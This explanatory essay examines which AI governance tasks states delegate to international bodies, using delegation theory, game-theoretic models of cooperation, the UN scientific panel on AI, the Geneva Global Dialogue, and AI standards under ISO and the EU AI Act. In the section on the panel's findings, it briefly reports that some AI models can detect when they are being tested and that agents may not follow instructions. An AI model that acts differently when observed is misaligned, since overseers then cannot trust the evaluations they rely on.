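# Which AI governance tasks states can delegate to international bodies

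## What delegation means, and why urgency and violence should matter

International delegation means that states authorize an international body to act on their behalf, within agreed limits. Governments delegate many routine tasks, such as setting aviation standards, but keep many other powers for themselves, above all the use of force. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question of what states should delegate. The United Nations (UN), the European Union (EU) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market economies, have all taken up AI governance. Meanwhile, individual governments regulate AI companies and restrict exports of AI chips on their own authority.

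According to one explanation of how states choose, the more urgent a problem is and the more violence it could bring, the more likely a state is to act alone, without waiting for others to consent. Political scientists developed the ideas behind this explanation in the 1970s and 1980s, when they were thinking about trade and nuclear weapons. A later political scientist also studied nuclear weapons and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

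### Delegation, pooling and the five functions

*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney, 2006) treats delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a state, the principal, to an international body, its agent. The state can take the authority back. Pooling is different because states decide jointly by vote, so a decision can bind a state that opposed it. States pool authority unevenly in the UN Security Council. Its fifteen members can vote to bind every UN member, but the five with a veto can block any binding decision they oppose.

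What a state delegates matters as much as whether it delegates. Governing anything involves five functions, which a dangerous stretch of road illustrates.

| Function | On the road | Between states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing facts | An engineer counts the crashes | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research |
| Setting rules | The council sets a speed limit | The International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards for air travel |
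| Monitoring compliance | A camera records speeds | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check stocks of nuclear material |
| Deciding in a particular case | A magistrate rules that one driver broke the limit | A World Trade Organization panel rules on one trade complaint |
| Enforcing the decision | A bailiff collects the fine | The UN Security Council orders sanctions, which member states carry out |

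States can delegate one function without delegating another. A state can let outsiders count its nuclear material and still refuse them any say over what happens next. Similarly, the IPCC's founders let it assess climate science but gave it no say over policy, and its motto is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral". In the last row, even a body with authority depends on states to carry out the work.

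*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, divides them more finely, into seven models. Several match a single function, such as building scientific consensus, but "stabilization and emergency response" involves more than one. Whoever handles an emergency has to establish the facts, decide and act in quick succession, so a state that wants an international body to respond to emergencies has to delegate several functions at once.

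### Who takes part

A multilateral body is an organisation or standing forum of three or more states with agreed rules. It may be universal, like the UN, regional, like the EU, or selective, like the OECD and the G7 (a group of large, rich democracies). Bilateral arrangements involve two states and often no delegation. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of nuclear arms treaties but made most of the decisions and did most of the monitoring themselves.

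Wider membership makes agreement harder. The UN includes almost every country, including many that other AI forums leave out. But in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil doubts that a single UN agency for AI could manage the rival interests of so many members. Nabil expects UN work on civilian uses of AI to get further than work on defence, where the major military powers disagree most. Smaller groups can often act sooner because their members already hold somewhat similar views.

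States can also work together without a treaty or a permanent staff, as the G7 does. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that informal bodies replace formal ones when states need more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or want weaker enforcement. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that officials in powerful states like informal bodies because they keep their freedom of action there, and that politicians like them as a way round domestic opponents of their foreign policy. He tests this account on a dataset of formal and informal bodies created since 1950. The two accounts can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a government may take an urgent problem to an informal body either for speed or to avoid supervision.

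### What states gain and what they give up

In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) single out centralisation and independence as the properties of formal organisations that explain why states delegate to them.

Centralisation means that staff and procedures are in place before the next problem arrives. Governments then do not have to negotiate again over who chairs, who pays and who drafts, and they can share specialists whom few could afford alone. Independence means that the staff can act within a set field without instructions from any one government. A finding that a country has broken a rule is more credible when the inspector does not work for the accuser. Independence also helps governments make believable promises, because others have more reason to trust a promise that an outsider can check than one that only the government making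 it interprets.

The Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe after the Second World War, is an early example. The United States gave the aid to a single Western European institution, which had to divide it among the recipient countries. The countries had to settle their competing claims there, whereas otherwise each could have bargained with Washington alone.

Delegating a task to an international body can leave states with less control, less secrecy and slower decisions. The body has its own staff and budget, and may come to put these ahead of the states that created it. States can respond with tighter instructions, but these reduce the independence that made the body useful. States lose secrecy because an inspector who can see whether a state is cheating can often also see things the state is entitled to hide. Decisions slow down whenever the body must consult its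 members before it acts.

How much sovereignty a state loses depends on the function it delegates. Bradley and Kelley, in *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008), tie this loss to the kind of authority the state grants and how far the results bind it. A state can ignore an advisory report with little consequence, but a binding ruling is harder to ignore, especially one that affects its defences.

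### Why betrayal is worse in security

The standard explanation of why states should find it harder to share authority over missiles than over tariffs starts from two simple games. Jervis (1978) applied them to relations between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

In the Stag Hunt, a group of hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. The hunt can fail even though all of them want the stag most, because a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave has reason to leave first. Cooperation is harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player also gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. If the game is played only once, each player has a reason to cheat whatever the other does. Repeating the game with no known end can support cooperation, because a player who cheats now gives up the benefits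 of cooperating later.

Much economic cooperation resembles the repeated game. In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), the political scientist Charles Lipson asked why repetition supports much less cooperation on security. When a government breaks a tariff promise, its partner loses some exports, notices the breach and retaliates, and the two sides meet again the following year. In military affairs, the loss from misplaced trust can be grave and immediate, and the victim may be unable to retaliate. Cheating is also harder to detect. Opponents of SALT II, the US-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, complained that the United States could not reliably verify Soviet compliance without inspectors on the ground.

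Jervis also considered security regimes, which are sets of rules and expectations that lead states to restrain themselves, and gave reasons why they are rarer than economic regimes. Security is competitive, since protecting one state often endangers another. Mistakes are hard to undo, and a government can rarely be sure how much security it has or needs. Security regimes are still possible. Under the Concert of Europe, after the Napoleonic Wars, the great powers moderated their rivalry because they expected each other to do the same.

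The line between economics and security is less sharp than this suggests. Lipson allowed for exceptions on the economic side, mainly in monetary affairs, and named the American decision of 15 August 1971 to stop converting dollars into gold as the most notable one. Some security questions involve less conflict of interest than some trade disputes. So it is better to judge an issue by the features that affect whether states can delegate it than by its label, and two of those features matter most here.

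Potential for violence is how much physical harm or military disadvantage a state could suffer if someone mishandles a problem or a partner cheats. Urgency is how little time a state has, after learning of a problem, before a response no longer helps. A government can take two years to fix a poor technical standard but may have only hours to stop an intrusion spreading through its hospitals.

Urgency and violence are both partly matters of judgement, and the danger officials believe they face drives their decisions. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they were all considering the same weapon and the same rival. Opponents believed the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

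### A threshold for cooperation

A simple arithmetic illustration makes the argument easier to examine, though neither Lipson nor Jervis put it this way.

Let acting alone be worth 0 to a state, as a baseline. If the state cooperates and its partner complies, it gains b. If the state cooperates and the partner cheats, it loses L. Early detection lets the state avoid some share of that loss, d, which runs from 0 (the warning comes too late to help) to 1 (the state escapes all harm). Write p for the chance that the partner complies. Cooperation then has an expected value of

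p × b − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

and it beats acting alone when that value is above zero, which means when

p > (1 − d)L / (b + (1 − d)L).

If b and L are both 10 and there is no early detection, the state should cooperate if it thinks the chance of compliance is above 50%. If L rises to 90, that threshold rises to 90%, and few rivals trust each other that much. If L stays at 90 but detection avoids nine-tenths of the loss, the threshold falls to about 47%, slightly below the original 50%.

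In these terms, violence raises L, and urgency lowers d because a warning is little use to a state with no time to act on it. Both effects are reasons to expect states to act alone on urgent and violent problems. The formula probably understates the combined effect because it treats p as fixed, even though the partner is making the same calculation. If each side knows that the other needs 90% confidence before it will cooperate, each has reason to lower its own estimate of p.

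It also suggests where delegation could help. Jervis observed that inspection makes cooperation more feasible among states that would cooperate if they expected others to do so, because it calms immediate fears and gives warning of later dangers. An inspectorate therefore raises d. Breaking one large bargain into small ones helps in a similar way. If a state splits an exposure of 90 into nine steps of 10, and stops at the first sign of cheating, it never loses more than 10. But a delegated body can also leak, make mistakes, or come under a rival's influence, and for a military secret any of these might add more to L than inspection saves.

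The baseline of 0 is also questionable, because acting alone is sometimes a strong option, though less so for smaller states. A government that controls a choke point in the supply of AI chips can influence what happens abroad through export controls. One with a large market can do so through domestic rules that foreign companies find easier to follow everywhere, which is known as the Brussels Effect. For such states, the extra gain from cooperating, b, is small, so the threshold is high.

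### The opposite prediction

The political scientist Daniel Deudney accepts that modern weapons make states highly vulnerable to one another and concludes that they therefore need more common authority. In *Bounding Power* (2007), a history of republican thinking about security, Deudney looks for a political order that avoids both anarchy and hierarchy. An interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), sets out the part of the argument about nuclear weapons.

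Deudney's argument begins with violence interdependence, meaning that people anywhere can now destroy people anywhere else. The world should therefore expect either a catastrophic war or a move from anarchy to some form of authoritative government. States historically formed when one group conquered its neighbours, or when several groups united against an outside enemy. But nuclear weapons make a rival easy to destroy and hard to conquer, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy. So although nuclear weapons make some form of world government necessary, it can't form in either of the usual ways. Deudney therefore drops the assumption that world government must mean a world state, and proposes binding mutual restraints, together with fewer weapons and slower procedures for using them.

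Jervis had already noticed that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has either to join a larger and safer unit or to become especially suspicious of everyone else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait to see what a troublemaker intended, so it preferred a loose system of consultation among the powers. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and wanted a tight system that regulated most disputes. Its vulnerability led it both to seek more international authority and, out of suspicion, to claim a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs.

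The disagreement is over the gain b in the formula, which measures how much better cooperation is than acting alone. Deudney argues that acting alone becomes ruinous once everyone has the means of mass destruction. If so, b rises along with L. With both at 90 and no early detection, the threshold returns to 50%. Violence discourages cooperation only if it raises the loss from betrayal faster than the gain from a kept agreement. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by task.

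The history of nuclear arms control partly supports each side. States banned some kinds of nuclear test, kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, Antarctica and the seabed, and agreed to substantial cuts in American and Soviet forces around the end of the Cold War. The high potential for violence did not prevent these agreements. But several of them kept weapons out of places where states had little to give up, and the deepest cuts came from two governments bargaining directly. Much of this arms control has since decayed. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) argues that the need for arms control is arguably greater than ever but its prospects are dimming, and blames states for failing to keep up measures that had worked. He once expected the use of a nuclear weapon to shock governments into reform, but by 2016 he thought it might just as well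 set off another arms race.

The need for cooperation and the willingness to cooperate may move in opposite directions, as people who agree on little else have noticed. The strategist Colin Gray, a sceptic of arms control, called it "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". Lipson remarked that as both superpowers came to fear a first strike, cooperation grew harder "precisely when it is most needed". Need grows with b, but willingness depends on whether p exceeds the threshold, and a more dangerous world can raise b while also raising L and lowering p.

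Timing may also matter. Proposals for common control of nuclear weapons dominated the debate between 1945 and about 1960. They flourished before any state had built a large arsenal, partly because many people thought war was coming soon. States also find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet rely on.

### Four combinations

Urgency and potential for violence vary separately, which gives four combinations. The percentages below are meaningful only as a ranking. They come from the formula with b set to 10, L set to 10 or 90, and d set to 0.9 for slow problems and 0 for fast ones.

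| | Low potential for violence | High potential for violence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low urgency | Technical standards: 9% | Checks on nuclear material: 47% |
| High urgency | A bank panic crossing borders: 50% | A suspected attack in a military crisis: 90% |

Where urgency and violence are both low, states need hardly any trust to delegate, so delegation should be common. Indifference is the more likely obstacle. A state has little to fear from a committee on test methods, but it may not see much reason to send its best people.

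Whether states will delegate an urgent problem with little potential for violence is harder to predict. Governments that first have to negotiate who does what will probably act alone in the meantime. But if they have already set up a body with emergency powers, urgency favours using it, because it can act while they are still arranging a meeting. Pandemics do not fit neatly into this category. They can kill millions, which is physical harm, but they seldom give one government a military advantage over another, so governments lack the fear of a rival that is central to Lipson's argument.

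The best test of the two theories is a problem that develops slowly but has a high potential for violence. Betrayal could do great harm, so a state has reason to keep control, but it also has time to inspect, proceed in small steps and respond if a partner cheats. If states refuse to delegate anything, the potential for violence is enough on its own to prevent delegation. If they accept inspection but keep enforcement for themselves, delegation depends on the function, and a rule that treats each problem as a whole is too coarse.

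The simple explanation most firmly predicts that states will act alone when a problem is both urgent and violent. Deudney would say that acting alone is most dangerous on these problems. His remedy is to reduce the urgency through arms control that "lengthens the fuse" by increasing the time between an alarm and an irreversible decision. States must agree on the slower procedure while the situation is still calm.

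## Scientific assessment: the UN panel on AI

If urgency and violence lead states to act alone, states should be most willing to delegate tasks that involve little of either. Establishing shared facts about AI nearly fits that description. A poor summary of AI research does no immediate harm and can be corrected the following year. In 2025 the UN gave this task to a new body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, despite US opposition that later became open.

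### How the UN set up the panel

UN members promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, created the panel on 26 August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote.

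The Assembly asked the panel for one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and for shorter briefs on particular themes. The panel reviews existing research and does not conduct its own. Like the IPCC, it may not prescribe policy, so it can tell governments that safety tests are unreliable but not which law to pass. It cannot demand documents from a company or inspect a data centre, though some proposals for an international AI agency include these powers. The Assembly also confined the panel to non-military uses of AI.

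The UN Secretary-General held an open call and recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and the United States and China each have two nationals on the panel. All members had to disclose conflicts of interest, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs.

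The Assembly still had to appoint the 40 panel members, and in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

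The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Many American allies disagreed, and Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. China urged the panel to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

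### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The main finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

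Safety tests have become harder to trust. Models may have memorised the answers during training, and some can detect when they are being tested. Companies design most of the tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow their instructions.

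The panel also reported that few countries have much influence over AI. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Citing UN trade and development figures, the panel said that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

Governments therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They can act now on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. More than 40 types of governance instrument already exist, but the panel found little evidence about how well they work. It also could not reach a confident conclusion about AI's effect on jobs, or how much AI increases the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic.

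Specialists already knew most of this, but it was new for 40 people from countries including the United States, China and Russia to broadly agree on it. Wording that so many people must agree on tends to be cautious. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

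She also said that members could refuse to support a wording and that their dissent would stay visible. But the published report does not show who dissented or on what. Readers learn only that the members broadly agree and need not endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise this as a smoothed consensus, since the panel's job includes documenting disagreement. They also point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' own tests while drawing heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

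### Why governments do not approve the text

Governments have much more control over the IPCC's reports. They help choose the questions and review the drafts. They also approve, line by line, the Summary for Policymakers, which is the part most officials read. Scientists remain responsible for the evidence, but a government can contest any sentence in the summary before publication. The approval process takes time and has become harder as climate policy has become more divisive, but a government will find it awkward to dismiss a summary it has approved.

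The resolution gives governments no right to approve or amend the AI panel's reports, though the Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year. The panel decided what went into its first report, and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government.

During the negotiations, states disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would get its rules of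 procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides such matters.

Independence from companies was less controversial in principle, but it may be harder to achieve. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. Tucker and colleagues want it to also publish the amounts and conditions of their donations and each member's interests. They say outsiders cannot check whether anyone has captured the panel, though they do not claim that anyone has.

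### The International AI Safety Report

A smaller group of governments had already commissioned something similar, the *International AI Safety Report*, at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio also chairs this report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Its advisory panel had one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but according to the report, the experts had full discretion over the content. Like the UN panel, they made no specific policy recommendations. The report covers only the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, while the UN panel also covers economic development,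 human rights, and the languages that AI serves badly.

The two projects overlap enough that Britain asked the UN panel how it would avoid duplication. Ressa described the Safety Report as an important source for the panel's work. The smaller group published a full report about 15 months after its summit, while the UN took about 21 months from promising a panel to publishing a preliminary report. Most of that time passed before the Assembly appointed the panel's members, who then needed less than five months to produce the report.

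The UN offers wider participation than the Safety Report. Every member state, including those that had no representative on the report's advisory panel, could vote on the UN panel's membership and question its co-chairs. This matters most to governments that cannot test advanced models themselves and might distrust an assessment commissioned by a group they did not belong to.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

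The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI policy. The panel has to present its annual report there. The Dialogue can't adopt binding rules, and it excludes military AI. Each year's co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion.

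The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Respondents chose whether to write in, so these rankings don't measure world opinion. The governments' answer makes sense for countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere. It may also explain why so many of them support UN work on AI, since states can accept help with capacity-building without giving an international body any authority over them.

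Delegations also disagreed about principles. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), in which three legal scholars compared the delegations' statements, found that the EU and Australia explicitly based their approach on human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. The scholars thought wider access to AI technology was the most promising common ground.

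The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided governments weigh its risks.
- Countries need help to close the gaps in computing power, data and skills.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
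- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These are broad enough for almost any government to accept. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

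### What states delegated

States gave the panel only part of the first of the five functions, assessing facts. It can summarise what companies publish about their models but can't make them disclose more. Governments kept control over rules, monitoring, individual decisions and enforcement.

States also kept control over the panel's future. The Assembly appoints the members and may reconsider the panel's mandate at the 2027 review. It provided support only from existing UN resources, so the panel depends on voluntary contributions for anything more. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings. States mainly gave up the power to edit the findings, a power they have in the IPCC.

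States had also excluded military AI, the most violent subject, from the panel's work in advance. This fits the idea that potential for violence discourages delegation, but it also makes the panel an easy test of that idea. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel would examine cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists but not military applications. That boundary may be difficult to maintain, because the same AI skills can serve criminals, terrorists and militaries.

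The American delegate spoke of sovereignty and competition when she objected to the panel, and she seems to have worried less about its reports than about UN regulation that might follow. The United States also has less to gain from cooperation than most countries, because its companies build many of the leading models and its government can test them, so even a slight risk of regulation could deter it. Urgency and violence do not explain the objection very well, since a literature review poses no military threat.

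The majority in the General Assembly could go ahead despite the objection, because no country has a veto there. This was a weak form of pooling, since the United States was outvoted but the decision required nothing of it. The panel met within three weeks, with two Americans among its members, and reported in time for Geneva. American opposition could still matter later, because American companies own much of the best evidence about advanced AI and the panel would have little recourse if they stopped sharing it.

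### Whether a yearly report can keep up

If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it increases by a factor of about three to eight between annual reports. The panel will therefore often be out of date on what the newest models can do. It would be much further behind if it took six to seven years, as an IPCC assessment does. Even at the slower rate, task length would double ten times in six years, a roughly thousandfold increase. The panel can report every year partly because it doesn't have to negotiate each line of a summary with governments.

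The EU asked in June how the panel would respond to developments between annual reports. Thematic briefs are one answer, and the panel had begun publishing them by November 2026. They are quicker, but Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny. The Safety Report had taken a similar approach with an interim update in October 2025.

An annual report is better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as which countries have computing power or whether safety tests are reliable. A government needs testers with access to a model to judge it if a company plans to release it next week. The evidence dilemma also means that fact-finding is sometimes urgent, because some facts are of little use if they arrive late.

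### Whether shared facts change anything

The panel's assessments bind nobody, and a government can ignore its report without breaking any obligation. Yet governments did not treat the panel as harmless. Negotiators argued over who could influence it, Ukraine withheld its vote because of one of the 40 members, and the United States forced a vote that it lost by 115. These disputes weaken the possible objection that states delegated assessment only because it is not binding, and that the panel is therefore little evidence of what else they would delegate.

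They had reason to care, because shared facts can affect later negotiations. Before a government agrees to limit its own AI companies, it has to estimate how dangerous the technology is and whether cheating could be detected. If the only estimates come from a rival government or the companies themselves, it can dismiss a warning as a bargaining tactic. That is harder when its own nationals helped write the warning. Oweke argues that climate and biodiversity assessments helped bring about collective action when they balanced scientific credibility with political support.

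There is little sign of such an effect on AI so far. The panel emphasized independent testing and the difficulty of controlling AI agents, but neither is among the four areas of convergence from Geneva. This is weak evidence against the panel, because delegations had had the report for only five days. The common understandings due in 2027 will be a better test. If governments agree to make independent testing a priority, the panel may have helped change what they are willing to negotiate, but the sceptic will have the stronger case if they agree only on capacity-building.

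## Long-run standards: technical committees and shared test methods

The UN panel may describe AI but may not tell anyone how to build or test it, which is the role of technical standards. A standard is an agreed document on how to make, manage or measure something, such as a shipping container or a software check. Writing standards is a way of setting rules. It involves little urgency or potential for violence, so the main obstacle to delegating it should be indifference. Delegation is common, but in Europe the obstacle was closer to strong interest than to indifference.

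### How a committee makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. China's is a government agency and the American one is a private organisation, so governments differ in how much control they have over their country's vote.

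The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a 51-page document that IEC (2023) dates to 18 December 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and checks through which an organisation controls its work with AI. An ISO standard normally goes through these stages, with the default voting times that Standards Norway teaches its own committee members:

1. **Proposal.** Members vote for 12 weeks on whether the project should start. Several of them must also promise experts.
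2. **Working draft.** A small group of those experts writes the text.
3. **Committee draft.** Committee members comment and vote for eight weeks, and the group may have to redraft more than once. They need consensus, which in ISO's usage means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a major point. It doesn't require unanimity.
4. **Enquiry.** As ISO explains, the draft then goes to all its national members, including those outside the committee, for three months. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
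5. **Final approval.** Members can hold one more vote of eight weeks, though they usually skip it.
6. **Publication.**

The whole process can take up to 36 months, though a committee can skip the committee draft to save time. National adoption takes longer still. Slovenia's standards body, for example, published its edition of 42001 in May 2026 (SIST, *Information technology*, 2026), more than two years after the original.

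The votes are a form of pooling, since a standard can be published even if a country votes against it. Losing a vote does little harm at first, because nobody has to follow the standard. The content of ISO/IEC 42001 also gave members little reason to oppose it. ISO describes the standard as a framework for assessing risks and impacts and for keeping AI work transparent and accountable, in any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The standard doesn't limit what a model may do. Two companies that accept very different levels of risk could both comply if each had a documented way of making its decisions.

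### How a voluntary standard gains force

The first way is certification, in which a company that follows 42001 can pay an outside auditor to confirm it. According to Sensiba's *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, the auditor first reviews the company's written policies and then checks whether its practice matches them. Sensiba, which sells such audits, promises that certificates bring market opportunities, but that depends on buyers. Once a hospital or a ministry makes certification a condition of its contracts, a supplier without the certificate loses the business, even though no law requires the certificate.

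Trade law is the second way, and it applies to governments themselves. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation must use any relevant international standard as a basis, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. If the regulation follows the standard and serves a legitimate aim such as safety, other members must presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to prove otherwise.

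A vote in a technical committee can limit what a legislature may later enact, even in a country that voted against the standard. In one case, the EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species, common in European waters, while an international food standard let other countries sell related species under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in its favour. It also rejected the EU's argument that only standards adopted by consensus should count.

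The limit is looser for AI. The agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a medical scanner with AI inside than to a chatbot offered over the internet. It also lets governments regulate for legitimate aims, including national security. After the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, a losing government could block a ruling by filing an appeal that the body could not hear.

### Europe's late standards

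The EU gave standards a more direct legal role in its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the European Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The EU still decides which standards have this effect. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks each finished standard against the Act, and the presumption begins only when it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

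CEN and CENELEC, two federations of European standards bodies, took on drafting the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, blames the complexity of the work, a tight timetable, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need for consensus among a very diverse group. JTC 21 also could not just copy the international standards, because parts of the Act have no counterpart in them. It wrote its own quality management standard even though 42001 already existed. Hundreds of experts took part and argued heatedly over working methods and the rules for participation.

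To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

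The legislators then changed the dates in the law. Their amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date as of late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit checks | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

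The amendment's preamble lists late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons for the new dates. But those dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses, so companies should not count on another extension.

The first harmonised standard, on quality management, arrived in October 2026. The others were still in development later that month. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, whose developers have separate duties under the Act.

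Writing the standards had been a low-urgency task, but it became urgent because a law with a deadline depended on it. The Act lets the Commission write its own technical specifications if the standards fail to arrive, and a spokesman told Euronews (2025) that it might consider temporary alternatives, but the EU mostly chose to wait. Job applicants will therefore go 16 months longer without the protections the Act promised them. The delay does real harm, but not the kind that would make a government regret having trusted an outside body with its security.

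### Who writes the text

Critics often complain that companies dominate standards bodies. Drafting takes years of meetings, and large companies can pay staff to attend, so the people who write a rule may work for the companies that must follow it. In December 2024 an organisation preparing a report on AI standards questioned the European Commission about the range of experts in JTC 21 and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

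One reply is that a standard is useless if the people writing it don't know how companies build the systems. Smith also calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. That gives some reassurance about who takes part, but less about who writes the drafts. The small drafting group of 2025 drew on experts who were already active, which probably favoured those whose employers could afford to send them.

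Poorer countries also struggle to shape standards. Every full member of ISO has one vote at the enquiry stage, so a small country has as much formal weight as the United States, but by then the text is nearly finished. A country that could not spare an expert for the working group can ask for changes or vote no, but it has little chance to shape the text's structure. ISO's cheaper grades of membership carry no vote on standards.

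The third complaint concerns rivalry between the United States and China. Whoever supplies the first draft of a standard often decides which questions the committee will discuss. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a group that is preparing "zero drafts" on AI testing, which are near-complete texts for standards committees to start from. The group is part of a consortium that also promotes the use of American AI. Chinese companies have proposed standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

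Still, neither the United States nor China can pass a standard alone, and a good first draft saves everyone time. Both belong to SC 42, which held its first full meeting in Beijing although the American standards body runs its secretariat. Their competition to write the text implies that both think the committee is worth winning over, though that may change if one of them regularly loses.

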